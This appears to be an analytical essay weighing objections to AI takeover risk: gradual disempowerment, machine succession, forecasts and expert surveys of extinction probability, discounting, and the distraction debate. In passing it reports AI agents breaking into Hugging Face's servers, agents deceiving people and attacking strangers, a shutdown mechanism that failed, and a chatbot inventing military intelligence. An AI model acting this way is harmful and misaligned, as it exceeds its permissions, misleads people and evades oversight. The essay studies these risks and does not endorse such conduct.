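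His charge is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. If one country restricts AI on its own, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. They think such restrictions would work mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. But they believe people can still intervene, and they propose tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. They make a good case that resistance would be difficult, but they don't show that it would fail, because they never estimate how strong it would be.

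A gradual replacement would give people decades to change their minds, but it could become harder to reverse over time. A company that dismisses its accountants can rehire them a year later, but after thirty years there may be no accountants to rehire, and the people who want the jobs back may have little to bargain with. People would have the most bargaining power at the beginning, when AI is mostly making life better and they have the least reason to object. So the time is useful only if they act early, on evidence that will still be ambiguous, like the figures on missing office jobs.

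### Property, votes and loyal machines

People might keep their power through ownership after losing it as workers. If human shareholders owned the AI companies, their wealth would grow with the machines' output. Voting rights do not depend on having a job either. In most democracies, pensioners do little paid work but are among the most powerful groups of voters.

Pensioners, however, live in countries that still need workers, among younger people who love some of them and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work were needed, that protection would be weaker. Most people also own too little to live on. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that even the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages, lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also depend on courts and police to enforce their property rights, and they may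 invest badly in an economy they no longer understand.

The aristocrats are a more comforting example than Millidge intends, because many of their families stayed rich for generations and nobody starved them. They mainly lost the ability to run the country. This suggests that property and law could protect people from the extreme form of disempowerment for a long time, while doing much less to prevent the milder form. That protection is not enough for anyone who counts the permanent loss of collective self-government as a catastrophe.

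Aligned AI might defend people where their own efforts fail. Yann LeCun expects everyone to have a personal assistant at least as smart as any AI system that tries to manipulate them, and to rely on that assistant as they do on a spam filter. Koçak and colleagues include this among LeCun's reasons for thinking people can manage the dangers of AI. Kulveit and colleagues list a similar remedy, AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with machine competition.

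Loyalty to individual users would not be enough. If ten thousand business owners each asked a perfectly loyal assistant how to cut costs, each assistant might honestly recommend replacing the staff. Each owner would benefit from following the advice, until so many workers had lost their wages that the businesses ran short of customers. The owners would all end up worse off because each did what was in their own interest.

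Loyal assistants could help with that kind of problem too. They might negotiate an agreement among all ten thousand owners in an afternoon and then monitor compliance, at a cost human negotiators could never match. Competition law might forbid some such agreements, and a large company could afford a much better negotiator than its employees could. Still, this seems to me the most promising reply to the argument for gradual disempowerment, because it uses the machines' abilities to fix the failure of cooperation that drives the process.

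### Handing over decisions on purpose

People may also give up control because they trust a machine's judgment more than their own. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) describes the real risk as "our progressive surrender of critical thinking". Its evidence is modest. It cites an experiment in which people who wrote with ChatGPT showed less activity in brain regions associated with memory and creativity, and it acknowledges that the recent decline in test scores in several rich countries began before most people used AI.

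In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately hand decisions over to AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman both publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

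Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sensible but limited. A passenger in a self-driving car no longer steers but still chooses the destination. Gradual disempowerment, however, would happen mostly through delegated tasks, such as deciding who gets a loan, screening job applicants, drafting regulations and advising ministers. If AI systems did all of these, and people approved the results without being able to judge them, the machines would largely be governing, even though nobody had voted for it.

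A better test is whether people can take a decision back. Many parliaments let an independent central bank set interest rates, and they can change the law if they dislike the results. A similar arrangement with an AI system might be reasonable if people outside the system could still tell whether it was doing well and could manage without it. Altman's and Wang's companies also have a problem by this test, because both sell agents that make decisions for people, and speaking up for human control does not make those decisions easier to check or reverse.

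Permanent handovers are harder to defend, even if everyone alive agrees to them, because they would also bind people not yet born. Those people could not undo the choice if it turned out badly.

### Machines as humanity's heirs

Some people would not regard replacement by machines as a loss. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for succession by machines instead of resisting it. The physicist Max Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for favoring humans over digital minds.

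Every generation gives way to the next, and few parents think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and live differently. If what matters is that there are minds that think, love and enjoy their lives, it is not obvious why those minds must be biological. Someone who would welcome aliens who were wise and happy has some reason to welcome machines like that too.

But children do not usually take their parents' food or push them out of public life. People alive now have their own interests, and most have never agreed to be replaced. A happier family would not be entitled to someone else's house, and a good future for machines would likewise not justify taking the world from the people who live in it now.

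It is also uncertain whether the machines that replaced people would be conscious, because nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is. Bostrom imagined a civilization that keeps growing more complex and productive after competition has eliminated consciousness, and called it "a Disneyland with no children", a phrase Kulveit and colleagues repeat. If the machines felt nothing, their succession would amount to extinction, even if the economy kept running. People who favor machine successors should find this possibility at least as alarming as anyone else does.

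Even someone who wanted machines to succeed humans, and was sure that machines could be conscious, would have little reason to welcome gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments would choose machines that were cheap and effective, and those machines might be miserable or care about nothing that Moravec or Sutton would value. Anyone who wants worthy successors should therefore want people to stay in charge long enough to find out what the machines are like.

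## The objection that the danger is too distant or too unlikely

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The joke has lasted because it combines several objections. Overcrowding on Mars is a long way off. The people who would suffer from it don't exist yet, so their troubles may seem to count for less than ours. Nobody could do much for them today. And people may never settle on Mars, in which case planning for overcrowding there is a waste of time.

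In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to worry. Governments would start work at once, because they couldn't know how long it would take to find a way of deflecting it. Russell also revised the Mars comparison. Because companies are spending heavily to make machines more intelligent than people, he thought the situation was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

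Russell's asteroid example shows that distance alone is no excuse for ignoring a danger. But in his example, astronomers have already calculated the asteroid's orbit, and nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Ng could therefore accept Russell's point about the asteroid and still ask for evidence that a comparable danger exists.

### Dates from 2027 to 2065

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May of that year about a demanding milestone. To meet it, an AI system on the market would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly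 non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as the human.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster's 50% date was 2047.

Six months later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published very different forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down a good deal. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if those humans were the best in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this soonest, had given it only even odds of happening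 before 2029. The group also put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts use different milestones. A company might automate its own research years before anyone sells a system that outperforms nearly every lawyer, manager and tax adviser at an acceptable price. The panel also answered before AI systems began resolving many famous mathematical problems. These differences don't explain the whole gap, because Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to develop such a system quickly. They disagree with the panel about how much AI speeds up its own development.

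Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. They calculate that progress was therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI would have sped up progress only about 1.2 times, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own work a month earlier. One estimate for one company, with a range that wide, is weak support for moving a forecast by more than a year, although it is more direct evidence than most forecasters have had.

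Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they used to extrapolate METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. But they couldn't say what length would amount to replacing a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers one and a half times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and they estimate how long the gain takes to double. Two doublings would make the gain 2, so programmers would work three times as fast. The method still depends on the doublings continuing.

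### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that they collectively expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one by 2040. AI systems settled two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026.

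In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. This weakens the case for dismissing executives' forecasts as exaggeration by people with something to sell.

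The fastest forecasts have also been wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. They later revised that figure to about 75%.

A single date can also hide how confused people are about what they expect. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates ought to be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in their survey the year before.

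The objection that the danger is far off is much weaker than it was in 2015, more because of the work machines now do than because of any forecast. Someone can still reasonably expect the hardest remaining abilities to take decades, but can no longer reasonably be confident that they will.

### Whether institutions will set the pace

On 10 November 2026, the day Lifland and colleagues published their update, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a more interesting version of the objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, which is much slower. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's achievements on problems with checkable answers and its achievements on open-ended ones. They also take the automation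 of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence.

Skeptics can point to history when they argue that institutions will adopt AI slowly. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most didn't rebuild their factories around them until the 1920s. Hospitals, courts and ministries may be slower still, which would give people more time to deal with being replaced.

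Slow adoption protects people less from an AI system that doesn't wait to be adopted. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers without any institution deciding to let them in. A system that tried to take over might eventually need a robot economy, which slow institutions would delay, but it could do great harm from inside the company that built it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't offer slowness as a reason to relax. They want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's dangers.

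### Whether future harm counts for less

Economists usually discount the future, counting $100 next year as worth slightly less than $100 today. A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a disaster *T* years away has probability *p* and would cost *L* lives, and work done today would remove a fraction *f* of the risk. With a yearly discount rate *r*, the work is worth

f × p × L / (1 + r)^T

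lives saved today. Let the disaster kill 8 billion people with a probability of 1%, and let the work remove a hundredth of that risk.

| Years until the disaster | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800,000 | 595,000 | 491,000 |
| 50 | 800,000 | 182,000 | 70,000 |
| 200 | 800,000 | 2,200 | 46 |

If the probability were 10% instead of 1%, every number in the table would be ten times as large. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a danger has to be about 78 years further away for the delay to cut its importance to a tenth. Two centuries of discounting can make almost anything negligible, but ten years of it hardly matters compared with the disagreement about *p*.

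Whether anyone should discount lives at all is a separate question. Economists often build the rate from two parts, using a formula that goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here *g* is the growth rate of people's consumption and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. An extra $100 will mean less to a rich great-grandchild than to us, so it makes sense to discount the money. This reasoning doesn't apply to being killed, because being killed is no less bad for someone richer.

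That leaves *δ*, the discount applied to harms and benefits only because they come later. Ramsey thought it could not be defended ethically. With a *δ* of 5% a year, someone in 1826 could have treated a single death in their own time as worse than 17,000 deaths today. The economist Nicholas Stern used a *δ* of only 0.1% in his 2006 review of climate change, and he included even that mainly because humanity might not survive to benefit from earlier sacrifices.

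Someone who rejects all this and cares only about people who already exist still has reason to take superintelligence seriously, though in 2015 they might have had a good reason to ignore it. Most people alive now should still be alive in 2050, the panel's median date, and nearly all of them will be alive in 2027. The case for acting no longer depends on future generations, which the table doesn't count, but counting them makes it stronger.

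### Whether anything useful can be done yet

If the fraction *f* in the calculation is zero, every value in the table is zero too, however likely the disaster. That possibility was a serious objection when Ng made his joke, because researchers would have been trying to fix machines that nobody knew how to build. Some early work did prove unhelpful, and Alexander Turner came to regard his own theorem about power-seeking as practically irrelevant to the problem he had hoped it would help with.

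Events have weakened this objection more than Ng's others. By 2026 researchers had real agents to study and real failures to repair. Anthropic's next model after Mythos 5 was far less willing to attack outsiders in tests, and OpenAI discovered, while the consequences were still small, that its automatic shutdown didn't work.

A better form of the objection is that the work would be easier later, when researchers will have better tools and know what the dangerous systems look like. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 54% of the researchers who answered called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field, yet they didn't generally think working on it then was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so few of them can have thought it useless.

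Postponing safety research raises the chance that it finishes too late. Taken at face value, the panel's median answers imply roughly a 20% chance that the milestone arrives by 2039 and a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. Suppose it would take 15 years to learn how to make such systems safe. Researchers who started now would finish in 2041, with a little over a 20% chance of being too late. If they started in 2035, they would finish in 2050, and the chance would be about 40%. Under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, they would probably be too late either way, which is an argument for delaying the milestone.

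Slowing AI development also takes preparation. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories, who included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the world currently lacks the technical and governance tools to do this. Inspectors can't check an agreement to slow down until somebody has worked out what they should measure, and that work needs to be done before an emergency.

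### What AI researchers put the probability at

The most quoted figure for the risk itself, 5%, also comes from the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of a question, all of which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Researchers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
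|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%. People who report that "AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5%" also leave out that the question covered disempowerment. A researcher who expected people to live comfortably under machines forever could have answered 90% without expecting extinction.

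In the middle row, respondents gave a higher probability for the second question than for the first. These answers are inconsistent, because if people lose control of AI and die out, then AI advances have caused their extinction. No individual contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both questions, but groups chosen at random should have given the narrower event the lower probability. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

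Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, which published *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in the danger. If other skeptics also declined for this reason, the survey overstated the field's concern.

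Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in her *FAQ*. Only 15% of the people she contacted took part in 2023, but that is fairly normal for a survey of this size. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning danger, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Most convincingly, researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so a crowd of worried activists can't have produced that result. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and described those results as coming soon.

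She responds well to doubts about who answered, but less well to doubts about how being asked affects people's answers. Grace and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when the question came with examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them may be smaller. Still, someone who has never considered a question and has to type a percentage may type 5 because it looks like a small number.

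According to Grace, the survey showed that some people who work on AI are worried about extinction, which people used to deny. She considers it much less useful for judging whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%.

Support among researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. That year, about 35% of respondents to Grace's survey said slower progress would make them more optimistic for humanity, while 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, reported in November of that year, in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The surveys had different questions and respondents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

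### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to find out whether people who disagree about such risks could persuade each other. According to Hadshar, writing with the institute, 169 forecasters took part over four months, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. They had incentives to predict accurately and to write persuasive reasons. They didn't converge, and in the results Karger and colleagues published in 2023, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

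It is hard to say whether to trust superforecasters or AI experts. Superforecasters have the better record on wars and elections, but by Todd's scoring they have been among the worst at predicting AI. Experts know more about the subject, but some chose it because they already feared AI. Forecasters who misjudged how fast AI improves could still be right about whether a capable machine would kill everybody.

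A later round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel helps to separate those two questions. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's answers depend heavily on how quickly AI improves before 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
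|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. An expert who thought the two equally likely, and gave the median answers, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. If the same expert became sure of rapid progress, the figure would rise to 10% without any new argument about the goals machines might have. Some of the panel thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed that many people. The median expert thought such a disaster likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

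The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed people who work in national security. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050.

Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. If the danger were the same every year, Williams's figure would mean an annual risk of 33%. Evan Hubinger's 10% within a decade would mean about 1% a year, roughly seven times the annual risk implied by a 10% risk by 2100, which is about 0.14%.

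### What the public believes

In polls, members of the public are more pessimistic than most experts. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) points out that 85% of the chatbot users in the same survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. People can sincerely believe that AI will probably kill their children and still use it, because one user's decision changes very little, just as people fly and drive while believing that emissions will do terrible damage.

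Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Donald Trump's. About half of all respondents thought the AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

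In that poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The answer choices offered to respondents probably explain much of the difference.

Politicians can use polls like these to learn what voters will support. But the polls are almost no evidence that the voters are right, since few respondents have any special knowledge of AI and many had just seen the same frightening news.

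### Moods with decimal points

Steven Pinker calls estimates of this kind "moods with decimal points". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes a similar complaint about "p(doom)", the industry's nickname for the probability that AI wipes people out. A percentage gives an alarming claim the authority of a measurement, she argues, when no data stand behind it. (She also turns Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030", so she has found another way for these numbers to mislead.)

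Critics who say that estimates of this risk are unreliable have good evidence. Joseph Carlsmith, who was more careful than almost anyone, admitted that his own estimate changed with his mood. The wording of a question can change people's answers by a factor of a million. An insurer can say that a house has a 0.3% chance of burning down this year because it has records of thousands of houses, but no comparable records exist for superintelligence.

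Forecasters can't check their calibration on human extinction. If someone gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, we can check whether it rained on about seventy of them, but extinction happens at most once and would leave no one to check the forecast. AI forecasters have the same problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers still have to find out how far that success carries over to less traditional questions, including those about what would follow if something else happened.

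But writers who avoid a vague number usually replace it with a vaguer word. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had supervised them, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Politico's "moderate risk" probably covers a similar range.

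Numerical estimates also make mistakes easier to spot. If researchers had all answered "quite possible", it would be hard to notice that they had rated a narrow disaster as more likely than a broader one that includes it.

The space shuttle is a good test of both views. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a shuttle on any flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the loss of Challenger in 1986, found that NASA's engineers thought the risk was closer to one in 100. Neither group had a large sample of flights to go on. The managers' figure gave false precision to their optimism, and Pinker would have been right to dismiss it. But the engineers' rough guess was close to the actual rate. By the end of the program, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

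The engineers knew their machine. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, a case that IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) takes as a model for thinking about AI. His colleagues could calculate how nuclei behave at high temperatures. People who estimate the risk from AI have no such theory, and nobody has built the machine they are assessing. Their figures deserve much less trust than those in either example, and should be given as wide ranges with a definition and a date. Pinker is right about the decimal points, but he would need a further argument to show that the risk is low, because nobody can know that a risk is negligible without being able to estimate it.

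### How small a chance people can safely ignore

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking if the chance of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*. A $20 smoke alarm that would save a $200,000 house is worth buying if the chance of a fire is above one in 10,000. If the fire would also destroy a town worth $2 billion, the alarm is worth buying if the chance is above about one in 100 million.

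Price thinks people who want to set aside the risk from AI need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously. He compares this to an emergency room, which treats many people with chest pain as possible heart attack patients, though most turn out to be fine, because sending the wrong patient home could be fatal. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The tournament's superforecasters, who were the skeptical side, put the risk from AI at 38,000 times that rate.

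On the evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold might make the rubber seals fail. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the seven people aboard died. Price concedes that the comparison is imperfect because those engineers had designed the part they were worried about.

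The manager's question had a serious point, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a tiny probability of an enormous loss can justify anything, then you should hand over your wallet to a stranger who threatens to destroy a trillion worlds, because you can't be certain he is lying. Price replies that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are nowhere near tiny.

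That reply is good enough for the present debate. It relies on the same estimates that Pinker calls moods, but they would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for the risk from AI to be nearly as improbable as the mugger's threat. The objection that the risk is speculative is still the strongest of the four in Ng's joke. Agents that deceive people and attack strangers have made one part of the story less speculative, but nobody has seen a machine pursue lasting power, and the later steps to a takeover remain guesses. This is a reason to lower the estimate, but lowering it to one in 10 million would take a much better argument.

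We can't work out from the slogan how much to give up. That depends on both *C* and *L*, and *C* differs enormously between precautions. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would easily justify paying for research and for shutdown systems that work. Stopping the development of advanced AI for twenty years is harder to justify, because AI might find treatments in that time for diseases that kill millions of people every year. With lives on both sides of the calculation, whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in ten matters a great deal.

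## The claim that fear of takeover distracts from present harms

Some critics object less to the probabilities given for an AI takeover than to the time people spend on them. In June 2023, a few weeks after AI researchers and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* ran an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, the editorial argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

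Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased AI, said that month that talk of extinction was a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American the same year that speculation about future machines draws attention from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies. The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or legislation away from present harms such as bias, fraud, misinformation, surveillance and job losses.

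Jacob Coxon's resignation revived the claim that fear of takeover distracts from present harms. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) lists dangers that need urgent legislation, including fraud, AI-generated child sexual abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy.

Branko Marcetic gives graver examples in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). In the spring of 2026, he writes, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help prepare a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes had already taken off when officials looked into the report and called off the operation to board the ship. Marcetic also describes an attack that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls, after American staff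 reportedly cut hours of target selection to minutes and assumed that an AI tool called Maven would catch any errors. He argues that AI already does immense harm because it makes mistakes and people trust it anyway, though he doesn't want people to ignore rogue agents or superintelligence.

### Where distraction could happen

Distraction could affect what people worry about, what the press covers, what funders pay for, what lawmakers regulate, or how far people hold companies responsible for their products. Evidence about one of these may be of little use in judging the others. For example, voters might worry about fraud as much as ever while a legislative committee uses its limited time to discuss extinction instead.

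In a 2023 essay for Noema, Richards and colleagues described how fear of takeover could distract from present harms, since people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. That is true, but it doesn't tell us which topics would get less attention. An hour on AI takeover might replace an hour on biased hiring software or pensions. It might even lead to another hour on hiring software, if a politician who came to hear about extinction stayed interested in AI.

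Fear of takeover can distract from present harms even while attention to those harms grows, because distraction means they get less attention than they otherwise would. Suppose a committee held 10 hearings on biased software last year and would have held 20 this year, but holds only 14 because it devotes the other six to superintelligence. Hearings on bias have risen by 40%, but there are still six fewer than there would have been without the distraction. Much of the evidence against the distraction claim shows only that total attention to present harms rose, so it can't rule this out.

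### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence on what people worry about comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

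Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential risk. Another group read about immediate risks, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

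The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
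|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the changes are increases. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the increase of 0.18 was clearly distinguishable from chance.

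The exception is the −0.42. In May, people who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as we would expect if the distraction claim were true. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the larger June experiment and found no significant effect, so the May result was probably a fluke. Still, they overstate their findings in the title. In the text they say, more accurately, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

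The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants gave existential disasters about the same ratings as immediate harms. Hardly anyone can believe that human extinction would matter no more than biased software, so many participants were probably not using the scale literally.

A person can also rate both dangers highly, but an editor with one front page has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures too, which come closer to a real choice, but based their conclusion on the ratings. Their participants read five headlines once, in 2024, so the results don't show what years of such headlines do to the public, let alone to a parliament or a foundation.

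### What persuades people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who were more receptive than most, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues also found very little search interest in "AI extinction" after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

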